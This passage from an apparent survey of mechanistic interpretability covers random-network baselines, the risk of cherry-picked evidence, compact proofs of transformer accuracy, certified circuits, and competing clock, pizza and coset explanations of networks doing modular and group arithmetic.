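*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with the language model BERT, its weights replaced with random ones. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe could predict this with some success. A correction for the number of tests should eliminate the correlations. The probe is a harder problem because its success may not be due to chance. Even a random network passes on information about its input words, and a word like "dreadful"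 is a good clue to the reviewer's opinion.

Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that their features can get surprisingly similar interpretability scores whether the transformer is trained or random. One possible reason is that text already has a sparse structure, which random layers largely preserve. A label like "legal terms" may then correctly describe when a feature is active but reveal nothing about what the model learned.

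The simplest remedy is to compare a result with what the same method finds in random networks. Suppose a probe on a trained model is right 84% of the time, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. On 99 copies of the model with random weights, the probe averages 78% and reaches 84% on three. Training then accounts for about 6 of the 34 percentage points by which the probe beats guessing. The p-value, which estimates how often a random network would do at least this well, is (3 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.04. When *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied a test of this kind to probes, some findings disappeared and others became much weaker.

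Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers to see whether a finding depends on it, or use a partly trained copy to see whether the finding appears before the model has learned the task.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the comparison with random networks a low bar, and proposes that researchers treat every explanation as a statistical estimate. They would first state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what forms it may take and how to measure its errors. They would then report the remaining error, with a measure of uncertainty, and test the explanation against specific alternatives.

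The circuit that a search finds can depend on the sample of prompts. Suppose a search keeps every attention head whose average effect is above 0.1, and 20 heads have a true average of almost exactly 0.1. Each of these heads has about an even chance of being kept, so the results from two independent samples will differ on about ten of them on average. Researchers can repeat the search on several samples and report how often each head appears. Larger samples reduce this variation, but they don't help researchers choose between two explanations that fit every prompt equally well.

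### Choosing which facts to report

Someone can also mislead with observations that are all true. Christiano and colleagues consider a sum A + B + C in which each term is either 1 or −1. With no information about the terms, the best estimate for each is 0, so the best estimate for the sum is also 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, and the proof has moved the estimate further from the correct value.

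Here the argument is misleading by chance, but an explainer who knows all the terms can mislead on purpose. Suppose there are ten terms, four equal to 1 and six equal to −1, so the sum is −2. The table shows the reader's best estimate of the sum, treating hidden terms as 0, and the range the reader can prove from the revealed terms.

| What the explainer reveals | Estimate | Proven range |
|---|---|---|
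| Nothing | 0 | −10 to 10 |
| The four 1s | 4 | −2 to 10 |
| The six −1s | −6 | −10 to −2 |
| Everything | −2 | −2 |

The proven range always includes the right answer, whichever terms the explainer reveals, but the estimate can be far too high or too low. With 10,000 random terms, each 1 or −1, the sum is typically about 100 away from zero, but an explainer who reveals only the 1s can raise the estimate to about 5,000.

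Suppose ten attention heads contribute to a logit difference, with four favoring the right answer and six working against it. An explanation that describes only the four helpful heads would make the right answer look almost certain, even though the network gets it wrong.

More evidence does not always solve the problem. Christiano and colleagues also consider the infinite sum of ±1/xˢ for x = 1, 2, 3 and so on, where s is between ½ and 1. If the signs are random, the sum is almost certainly finite, but the positive terms alone add up to infinity. An explainer can therefore raise the estimate as far as they like by revealing more positive terms, however many terms the reader has seen.

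It helps to know how the explainer chose what to reveal. A reader who sees the four 1s, and knows that the explainer reveals every 1 and nothing else, can infer that the other six terms are −1. So it is useful that Lindsey et al. and Gao et al. disclose how they selected the cases they describe.

No formal method yet guards against cherry-picking, which *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) lists as an open challenge. The paper suggests penalising an argument for each computation it presents, which would favour short explanations over long lists of selected terms. This penalty would help in the search for good arguments, but a bad argument could still skew the estimate.

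### A checklist

Before relying on an explanation, a reader can check whether the researchers:

- looked for a second explanation that passes the same tests, and tried an input or intervention on which the two disagree;
- restricted the mapping between network and algorithm before fitting it, and tested it on names, numbers or facts that it was not fitted to;
- compared patching a direction with patching the whole component, and checked how much of the effect comes from a part of the direction that later layers ignore;
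- repeated the whole analysis on networks with random weights and on new samples of prompts;
- reported how many components and prompts they examined, and how they chose the ones they describe.

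## Turning an explanation into a formal proof

One reason to want proofs about networks is that a proven range contains the right answer even when the evidence behind it was selected, whereas an estimate based on selected evidence can be far from the truth. Gross and colleagues used their explanation of the largest-number transformers to write compact proofs of statements such as "this network is right on at least 95% of sequences".

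### A general argument and a computation

Each theorem has the form

E[f(label, M(input))] ≥ b

where the left side is the network's accuracy over all sequences and b is the proven lower bound. The proof has two parts. One is a procedure that turns the weights of any network of this design into a number, together with a mathematical argument that the number never exceeds the network's accuracy. The other is a record of running the procedure on one network. If it returns 0.95, that network's accuracy is at least 95%.

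Researchers write the argument once and can reuse it for all 151 networks. Because the argument is short compared with the record of the computation, Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the computation. A procedure that always returns a bound of 0 is valid and requires no arithmetic, but the bound is useless.

An explanation lets the procedure skip work, but the procedure must then assume the worst possible value for everything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal, or worst-case, ablation. For example, suppose that the explained parts of a network put the right answer 5 logits ahead on some input, and that the unexplained parts can change this lead by up to 3. The lead is then at least 2, so the network is certainly right. If the unexplained parts could change the lead by up to 6, the procedure would have to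 count the network's answer as wrong, even if the actual change is close to zero.

A mistaken explanation therefore produces a weak bound, never a false one.

### Three distinct numbers are enough

The brute-force proof runs the network on every sequence. It gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, and takes about 2^47 (140 trillion) operations. Gross and colleagues chose sequences of four numbers because brute force was not feasible for longer ones.

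Their second proof checks only sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It relies on a property of attention that they call convexity, which is easiest to see without the small effects of position. Take a sequence t₁ to t₄ whose largest number is m and whose last number is q, and consider a wrong answer j. Let v(t) be the amount by which full attention to the number t favours j over m, and let d be the amount by which the direct path favours j over m. With aᵢ as the shares of attention, the network prefers m to j if

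a₁v(t₁) + a₂v(t₂) + a₃v(t₃) + a₄v(t₄) + d < 0

Each share is e^S[q, tᵢ] divided by the same positive total, where S is the attention table. Multiplying by that total gives an equivalent condition:

w(t₁) + w(t₂) + w(t₃) + w(t₄) < 0, where w(t) = e^S[q, t] × (v(t) + d)

For a fixed m and q, each number now contributes a term that does not depend on the others. In the sequence 50, 12, 30, 7, the terms for 12 and 30 add up to at most twice the larger term. So if the condition holds for both 50, 12, 12, 7 and 50, 30, 30, 7, it also holds for 50, 12, 30, 7. The same reasoning applies to every wrong answer, so a network that gets the two simpler sequences right must get the mixed one right.

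The procedure also has to account for position. For copying, it assumes the worst position. For attention, Gross and colleagues prove that the worst order puts equal numbers next to each other once the positions are sorted by how much attention they attract, so the procedure needs to check only a few orders. In total, it has to consider about a million cases.

It can then count correct sequences without running the network on them. Suppose the largest number is 50 and appears once, the last number is 7, and 45 of the 50 smaller numbers pass when they fill both remaining places. The network is then right for all 45 × 45 ways of filling those places with passing numbers, whichever of the first three positions holds the 50. This certifies 3 × 45 × 45 = 6,075 of the 7,500 possible sequences.

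This proof takes about 2^25 (34 million) operations and gives an average lower bound of 95.3% on accuracy. The bound is lower than the true accuracy partly because an error on one input can prevent the procedure from certifying others that the network gets right. For example, if the network gets 50, 49, 49, 12 wrong, the procedure cannot certify 50, 49, 30, 12, although the network may well get that one right because the 30 attracts hardly any attention.

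Gross and colleagues call the proof cubic because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of possible inputs at each position, here 64. The length of the list affects the computation much less. For lists of 5, 10 and 20 numbers, the cubic proof gave average bounds of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4% in under two minutes. Brute force on lists of 20 would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times as many as training GPT-3.

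### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

A sub-cubic proof cannot check every combination of largest, last and third number, so it has to use more of the explanation, in particular that attention rises with a number's size and hardly depends on which number comes last.

The procedure takes a gap as input for each possible largest number. It treats all numbers at least that far below the largest as one group, and assumes that each has the worst copying behaviour of any number in the group. It counts sequences with a number inside the gap as wrong. Finding good gaps can take longer than the brute-force proof, but this does not lengthen the proof itself, which only has to list the gaps and check that they work.

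A rough calculation shows how much this assumption lowers the calculated lead. In the network described earlier, the correct answer leads by at least 7 logits when all attention goes to the largest number, and a wrong answer leads by about 43 logits when all attention goes to another number. If the largest number is 50 and the other three are at most 47, then with the average rise in attention the 50 gets at least 93% of the total. Its lead is therefore at least 0.93 × 7 − 0.07 × 43, or about 3.6, which leaves some room for the worst the direct path can do. If the other numbers can be as high as 48, the 50's share may fall to 80% and the calculated lead to −3.1, so the procedure has to count these sequences as wrong. The earlier calculation with average values gave a lead of 12.9 for one 50 and three 48s.

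With a gap of 3 throughout, about 12% of all sequences would have a number inside the gap. With a gap of 5, about 23% would.

Gross and colleagues tried 100 sub-cubic strategies, and the table gives average results for some of them. "Simplified" means the proof replaces a table with its strongest channels and puts an upper bound on the remaining error without calculating the whole table. The last column gives roughly how many values the proof must take from the network because the explanation does not supply them.

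| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, without separating averages | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |
| Simplified attention table | 2^22 | 67.5% | 2^12 |
| The same, with a cruder error limit | 2^22 | 28.4% | 2^12 |
| Simplified direct table | 2^21 | 63.3% | 2^13 |
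| The same, with a cruder error limit | 2^21 | 0.0003% | 2^13 |
| Attention table simplified further | 2^21 | 31.6% | 2^12 |

The simplifications save little or no work in a network this small, but they would save more with a larger range of numbers. The bound of 0.0003% corresponds to about 57 sequences. These are probably sequences that repeat a single number, such as 50, 50, 50, 50, which the procedure checks exactly.

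Separating averages doubles the basic sub-cubic bound because it avoids some impossible worst cases. For example, suppose one part of the network adds 10 to the right answer's lead for some numbers and subtracts 10 for others, while another part does the opposite, so their sum is always zero. A procedure that takes the worst value of each part separately gets −20, which never happens. If it moves the first part's average for each number into the second part before taking the worst values, the large effects cancel and only small deviations remain.

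### What the bounds reveal about understanding

Counting the values that each proof leaves unexplained shows why a shorter proof needs more understanding. Brute force treats the network as a list of 64 logits for each of 16.8 million inputs, or about 2^30 values. The cubic proof uses the network's division into paths, so it leaves only the 12,800 entries of the five tables unexplained. To shorten the proof further, Gross and colleagues had to use patterns within the tables.

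In these attempts, the researchers also found that replacing every row of the direct table with the average row hardly changed the bound, which confirmed that the direct path depends little on the last number. They could not find a short way to check the copying table, which is also the part they cannot explain simply.

The proofs that use the most understanding also discard the most detail, so more understanding does not consistently give a higher bound across the whole table. It is fairer to compare networks that have the same kind of proof. One group of proofs keeps only the strongest channel of the attention table, which describes some networks more faithfully than others. The bounds were generally higher for networks in which this channel was more dominant. In the proofs with the clearest trend, its dominance accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound, and for 22% to 42% in networks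 trained on other versions of the task. This is moderate evidence that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for scoring any causal explanation of a network. The bound measures the explanation's accuracy, and the proof's length measures its simplicity. Both are needed because, as Gross points out, a complete record of running a network on every input would perfectly pass the usual tests of faithfulness without explaining anything. But the method can rank explanations only when the bounds are well above zero, which is rarely possible for a large network.

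### How small errors compound

Much of the loss in the shortest proofs comes from parts of the network that look like random noise. The attention table is the product of four matrices, and the leftovers described earlier are what remains of each matrix after its main patterns are removed. These leftovers have little effect. Together they change the difference between two scores by at most 1.85, about a quarter of a step between neighbouring numbers.

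However, to establish the figure of 1.85, a proof has to multiply the four matrices together, which a short proof is meant to avoid. The alternative is to measure each matrix separately and assume that their errors combine in the worst possible way.

| How the proof limits the error | Largest possible change | In steps between neighbouring numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
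| Best shortcut found at moderate cost | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Product of the four largest singular values | 43 | 6 |
| Product of the matrices' overall sizes | 2,732 | 390 |

The last method is the quickest, but the numbers in the task span only 63 steps, so a possible error of 390 steps makes the bound useless.

The limits grow so quickly because a worst-case calculation does not allow errors to cancel. When two of these matrices are multiplied, each entry of the result is a sum of 32 products. If each product is 0.1 or −0.1 at random, the sum is typically about 0.57 in size, but the worst case is 3.2, nearly six times as much. After three such multiplications, the worst case is about 180 times the typical size.

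Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors don't build up. ARC sees this as an instance of the wider difficulty of proving a lack of structure. The digits of π look random, for instance, but nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros. A proof about a network has to cover every way its parts could interact, including interactions irrelevant to the behaviour in question. ARC concludes that provable guarantees are an unworkable long-term goal for large networks, and prefers to estimate these errors rather than bound them.

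### What a proof guarantees

A correct proof is final, but it establishes only the stated property on the stated inputs. The 95.3% figure is a lower bound on average accuracy on lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, with all lists equally likely. The network's actual accuracy may be higher, and the bound does not apply to longer lists.

The procedure certifies groups of sequences, so researchers can reweight those groups to get a bound for another distribution over the same sequences. If that distribution contains many sequences whose largest numbers are close together, such as one 50 and three 49s, the bound may be very low.

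These proofs also have some gaps. The general arguments concern exact real numbers, but a computer rounds every result. Gross and colleagues expect that existing methods can handle the rounding, but leave this to future work. They also only outline parts of the argument for the sub-cubic procedure, so it may contain a mistake.

### Beyond the largest-number networks

Later proofs cover more kinds of components. Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025), in *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, developed an algorithm that can sometimes prove that no continuation of a given text, up to a given length, changes a trained transformer's output. They tested it on a one-layer transformer with a multi-layer perceptron and layer normalisation (which rescales activations), neither of which the largest-number networks have. This property is narrower than accuracy, since an output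 can stay the same and still be wrong.

People have had to write a new argument for each kind of model and task, which *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) calls the key bottleneck. Its proposed solution is a general procedure that turns a crosscoder, with its single list of features for many layers, into a proof. The procedure limits the difference between the real activations and the crosscoder's copy, one layer at a time:

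error after layer l ≤ K × (error after layer l − 1) + new error at layer l

K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs.

In a perceptron, part of the new error comes from features that act on the same neuron, because their effects do not add up. The procedure keeps the feature with the largest effect on each neuron and treats the others as error. In ordinary crosscoders for a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the largest feature accounted for only 30% of the total effect on a neuron. Training the crosscoder to concentrate the effect raised this to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. Raising it to 80% increased the reconstruction loss by about 20%. The resulting bounds are informative for a single perceptron layer, but those for the whole model are still useless.

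In *BlockCert*, Andric (2025) proves a similar rule for a stack of layers and confirms it with Lean, a program that checks proofs. If replacing layer i causes an error of at most εᵢ, and layer j can magnify a difference by at most Lⱼ, the final error is at most the sum of each εᵢ multiplied by the Lⱼ of every later layer. With 20 layers and an error of 0.001 at each, the limit is 0.02 if no layer magnifies differences, but about 1,049 if every layer can double them.

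Andric also produces "certificates" for language models as large as Llama 3.2 3B. These record how closely a replacement matches each layer on a particular set of prompts (only two in the GPT-2 Small test), so they do not prove anything about the models' general behaviour. Because the replacements are copies of the original weights, they explain nothing, which is also true of a brute-force proof, but they lack such a proof's coverage of every input.

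AI systems that write proofs could reduce the work of producing general arguments, but as late as June 2026 *Interactions between crosscoder features* was still seeking an alternative to writing them by hand. Even if writing them took no effort, the bounds would stay loose until a person or an AI system found structure in the weights that rules out the worst cases.

### Certified circuits

Researchers can prove that a circuit behaves like the full network, instead of proving that the network is accurate. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this with a verifier, a program that calculates limits on a network's outputs over a continuous range of inputs. They join the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input, then use the verifier to check whether the two sets of logits can differ by more than a chosen amount on any image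 close to the examples.

Their search starts with the whole network and removes components one at a time, keeping each removal only if the remaining network still passes. They compared this with a search that tests each removal only on sampled images. The networks all classify small images. A component is a neuron in networks that classify digits and a convolutional filter in the others.

| Images | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the range | Average size, sampled / certified | Time, sampled / certified |
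|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.2 s / 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.3 s / 612 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.1 s / 991 s |
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 s / 180 s |

A circuit can match a network on the sampled images and fail on others that look almost the same. The certified circuits all hold throughout the range of inputs and are only slightly larger than the uncertified ones. Hadad and colleagues can also certify that a circuit keeps working when the rest of the network takes any activations it could produce on a range of inputs. Circuits found by ablating with zeros or averages passed this test only 33% to 63% of the time.

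Removing components one at a time can still leave unnecessary ones. Suppose a circuit adds three binary signals, x₁, x₁ and x₂, and outputs 1 if the total is odd. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is x₂. Removing either copy breaks the circuit, but removing both does not. Hadad and colleagues prove that the one-at-a-time search avoids this problem if it certifies both kinds of robustness and the ranges meet certain conditions. The verifier limits the method to small networks.

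Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, reach larger networks, including GPT-2 Small and the image classifier ResNet-101, by proving something different. They certify that a circuit would stay the same if someone slightly changed the set of examples used to find it. They delete examples at random, repeat the search 1,000 times, and keep only components that appear in nearly every result. If each example has a probability p of being deleted and a component must appear in more than a share τ of the searches, the decision to include it is stable under

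r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p

changes to the examples, rounded down. In the main image experiments, p is 0.6 and τ is 0.95, which gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers one added, removed or replaced example. With larger sets of examples, it can cover up to 59. The guarantee is statistical, with a confidence of 99.9%.

Certification addresses the problem of circuits depending on the sample of prompts. For the name sentences, the certified circuit needed 13% of GPT-2 Small's connections to reach full accuracy, while the ordinary search needed 30%. But a stable circuit can still describe the network badly. On ImageNet photographs, the certified circuits averaged 95% accuracy, compared with 78% for the full ResNet-101. Each circuit was tested only on photographs of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that always answered "crocodile" would have scored 100%.

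## Rival explanations of modular and group arithmetic

Compact proofs can also help researchers choose between conflicting explanations. The best-documented conflicts concern small networks that learn to do modular addition or combine permutations. Researchers have revised the explanations of these networks several times since 2023, so we can see which parts of the first explanations lasted.

### Addition as rotation

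In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues explained how a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The transformer has four attention heads and a perceptron layer of 512 neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got nearly all the others right.

According to their explanation, the network places the numbers around circles. On a circle of frequency k, each number is k/113 of a full turn beyond the previous one, so the number a is at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. The attention and perceptron layers then multiply these values to get the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

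cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, the output weights compare the combined angle with the angle of each possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

This is largest, at 1, when c is the right answer.

On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, the number 9 is at 270°, with cosine 0 and sine −1. The number 5 is at 150°, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5. The formulas give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87 for the sum, which correspond to 60°, the angle of 2. The logit is 1 for the answer 2, 0.87 for 1 and 3, and −1 for 8.

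With one circle, the right answer's logit is only 0.13 higher than its neighbours' on the 12-hour clock, and the difference would be 0.0015 with 113 numbers. The network therefore adds the results from five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the 12-hour clock, adding a second circle of frequency 5 gives the right answer a logit of 2 and every other answer at most 1.

Nanda and colleagues found support for this in the weights and activations. The embedding has substantial weight at only six of 56 possible frequencies, and later layers use five of them. The weights from the perceptron to the logits consist almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along each direction, the cosine or sine of w(a + b) explains 93% to 98% of the variation in the perceptron's activations. Of the 512 neurons, 433 also fit a formula made of sines, cosines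 and their products at a single frequency.

They then replaced parts of the network with the matching parts of the explanation, or removed them, and measured the loss.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the neurons' terms in a + b at the five frequencies | 0.00000006 |
| Keep only the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
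| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

A network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of 4.73, so nothing useful remains without the ten directions. Removing what the explanation leaves out slightly improves the network.

The explanation also accounts for grokking, an odd feature of the training. The network got its training pairs right early on but failed on new pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose suddenly. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how badly it did without them, and found that the rotation mechanism formed gradually from about pass 1,400. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only later, as the network lost the weights it had used to memorise the training pairs.

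All this is strong evidence about the features. The evidence for the multiplication step is weaker, because the experiments show that the perceptron outputs the right products but not how it computes them.

### The pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this mechanism the clock algorithm and found that a similar network can add in another way. They trained networks to add modulo 59, including an ordinary transformer and one whose attention was fixed to give both inputs the same weight. Attention that varies with the input lets a network multiply, whereas fixed attention can only add the vectors for a and b.

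The second network also places numbers on circles, but it works with the midpoint between a and b:

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can work out the sum from the line. The perceptron has to double the angle from w(a + b)/2 to w(a + b), which it can do approximately with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Zhong and colleagues named this the pizza algorithm because the midpoints lie inside the circle, in regions shaped like slices. The two algorithms give these logits:

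clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

For the right answer, the second cosine is 1, so a clock network's logit should be the same for every pair. A pizza network's logit should depend on how far apart a and b are. These are the values for four pairs that add up to 2 on a 12-hour clock:

| Pair | Clock logit for 2 | Pizza logit for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
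| 8 + 6 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 11 and 5, whose sum is 4, is also the centre, so a pizza network with only this circle could not tell the two sums apart. When the modulus is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs are nearly opposite.

Zhong and colleagues turned this contrast into a test. They grouped the inputs by a − b, measured how much the right answer's logit varied within each group, and divided the average by the logit's variation over all inputs. The result, which they call distance irrelevance, is 0 if the logit depends only on a − b and close to 1 if a − b doesn't matter. It was 0.17 for the fixed-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one.

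They also checked whether a small change to the vector for a affects the logits the same way as an identical change to the vector for b. The similarity was 99% in the fixed-attention network and 33% in the ordinary one. The result is less informative about the fixed-attention network because its design almost guarantees a high score.

Zhong and colleagues also removed all but one of the circles from the embedding. The fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at particular differences between a and b, whereas the ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. With three circles, the fixed-attention network was right 91.4% of the time and the ordinary network every time. When they compared the fixed-attention network's logits with the two formulas, one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the logits' variation and the clock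 formula about 75%.

They then trained many networks with attention partway between fixed and ordinary. Networks with little variable attention mostly matched the pizza pattern, while those with more mostly matched the clock pattern. Wider networks needed a larger share of variable attention before they switched to the clock pattern, and a very wide network with ordinary attention matched the pizza pattern after several attempts. Some networks may use both algorithms on different circles.

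However, these comparisons only include networks that arrange the numbers in nearly perfect circles. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers did so, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Neither algorithm, as described, explains the networks that arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves and added just as accurately.

### What the perceptron computes

Zhong and colleagues had run the network on every input to confirm that the perceptron doubles the angle. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out from the weights how it does so. They trained 151 transformers with fixed attention and studied one in detail.

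Each neuron in this network works mainly at one frequency and has its own phase, φ, which is the angle of the midpoint to which it responds most strongly (apart from a sign). The phase of its output weights is almost exactly 2φ. Yip and colleagues realised that adding up such neurons approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

The integral runs over phases from −π to π, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to an approximation of the area under the curve. For 0 + 0 and the answer 0, the integral is 0.67. Eight neurons with evenly spaced phases approximate it as 0.79, and sixteen as 0.69. The real network has 512 neurons split among four main frequencies, and its approximation error was 3% to 5%.

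With this explanation, one can prove an upper limit on the error without running the perceptron on every pair. The proven limits were 48% to 70%, far above the actual error but below 100%, where a limit would be useless. They are loose partly because Yip and colleagues could not efficiently account for errors that cancel between neighbouring rectangles. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had matching main frequencies in its input and output weights. For 82% of the circles in those networks, the actual errors were below 10%.

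Yip and colleagues also found something that seemed to contradict the pizza explanation. Across all the logits of their main network, the clock formula explained 98% of the variation and the pizza formula only 86%. The reason is that most neurons have a weaker second frequency, twice the main one, which adds roughly the following to the logits:

−cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c))

When a and b are nearly opposite, the pizza factor is close to 0 and −cos(w(a − b)) is close to 1, so this term contributes most where the pizza algorithm is weakest. If it were 0.4 times as strong as the main term, the combined factor would vary only between 0.4 and about 0.7, instead of between 0 and 1. The logits would then look much more like those of the clock algorithm, although the network would still be adding using midpoints.

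Zhong and colleagues had noticed similar extra circles in their network but found that removing them hardly affected its final accuracy, which was still 99.7%. The second frequencies matter more for the size of the logits than for which answer has the largest logit.

So a network's logits are uncertain evidence of its mechanism. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that the clock formula explains 81% of the variation in artificial logits from a perfect pizza network, and that the pizza formula does equally well on a perfect clock. The paper therefore also measured distance irrelevance in its own networks, which add modulo 31, and found values between 0.976 and 0.990. These values rule out a plain pizza pattern in the logits, but not a midpoint mechanism with strong correction terms.

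### One algorithm for both?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more general description that covers both algorithms. It is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. On a 12-hour clock, the answer to 9 + 5 leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 3, so it must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. It also leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 4, so it must be 2, 6 or 10, and only 2 is in both lists.

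A prime such as 59 cannot be split up in this way. But a neuron of a given frequency fires only when the answer lies on a certain part of that frequency's circle, so its firing still narrows the answer to a set of numbers, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Other frequencies order the numbers differently around the circle, so they pick out different sets. With enough frequencies, the right answer is the one that best fits all the sets.

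This needs few frequencies. McCracken and colleagues derive a formula for how many random frequencies are enough. Suppose each frequency contributes at most 1 to a logit. Then for a modulus of 113, four frequencies give at least an even chance that the right answer's logit exceeds every other by 0.4. For a modulus of a million, 12 frequencies give at least an even chance of a margin of 1.2.

The number of frequencies in trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. In transformers and perceptron networks of one to four layers, McCracken and colleagues also replaced first-layer neurons with simple waves in a and b, usually without reducing accuracy. Later layers of the transformers needed more complicated formulas. With a modulus of 66, which has exact remainders, the networks used the corresponding frequencies more often than others.

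The proposal still includes the circles but describes differently what the network does with them. It covers more networks than the clock or the pizza explanation, partly because it doesn't specify how a network combines a and b on a circle. McCracken and colleagues originally treated the clock and the pizza as two different ways of combining them.

Later that year, some of the same researchers argued in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) that the clock algorithm does not occur naturally. They examined what the perceptron's neurons receive at one frequency in one clock network and one pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released. Under the clock algorithm, these inputs should lie on the edge of a circle, but in both networks they filled a disc, as midpoints do, and two dimensions captured over 99% of their variation.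 The neurons in both networks also fired most strongly when a and b were close together.

If this is right, the original explanation was wrong about where the multiplication happens. The network adds the vectors for a and b, and the perceptron produces the products when it sets negative values to zero. This is compatible with most of what Nanda and colleagues measured, since they found the products in the neurons' outputs. It does not explain why the two kinds of network have such different logits. The correction terms that Yip and colleagues found might be the reason, but they studied only networks with fixed attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also prove that the clock is impossible, but only if each neuron receives one wave in a plus one in b, with phases that follow certain patterns.

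Earlier work had reported that transformers trained on modular multiplication use all frequencies, unlike those trained on addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) shows that they only appear to do so because the numbers are listed in their usual order. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is 3², 4 is 3⁴ and 1 is 3⁰. To multiply 2 by 4, one can add the exponents on a six-hour clock, where 2 + 4 gives 0, so the answer is 3⁰, or 1. When Nguyen arranged the numbers by exponent, a few frequencies stood out, as they do for addition.

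### Combining permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set of operations in which doing any two in succession amounts to a single operation in the set, and every operation can be reversed by one in the set. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects also form a group. Researchers have also studied networks that receive two of these rearrangements and have to identify the one that results from doing both. The order of the two matters, unlike in addition.

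*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the clock explanation to groups. It proposed that networks use representations instead of angles. A representation assigns a matrix to each operation so that combining operations means multiplying their matrices. The network multiplies the matrices for the two inputs, then multiplies the result by the matrix that reverses a possible answer. It scores that answer by the trace of the final matrix, which is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. For rearrangements of five objects, using the simplest matrices, the trace is the number of objects that end up where they started. Reversing the right answer returns all five objects to their places, while reversing a wrong one leaves at most three in place.

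Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different explanation, in which neurons distinguish sets of rearrangements called cosets. One coset contains the 24 rearrangements that move object 1 to place 3. A neuron's two inputs cancel when the combined rearrangement belongs to its coset. When they don't cancel, the neuron can fire and raise the logits of answers outside the coset. Together, these neurons rule out the wrong answers.

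Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both groups of researchers had described the neurons' weights correctly but incompletely. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the neurons multiply matrices. Many different weights would make the inputs cancel at the right time, as the coset explanation describes, but some of them would make the network perform badly.

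The explanation lacked a small set of vectors that the representation's matrices permute. In the simplest case there are five vectors, one for each object, and the network needs a neuron for each of the 25 combinations of an object and a place. The following example omits a constant that shifts all the logits equally.

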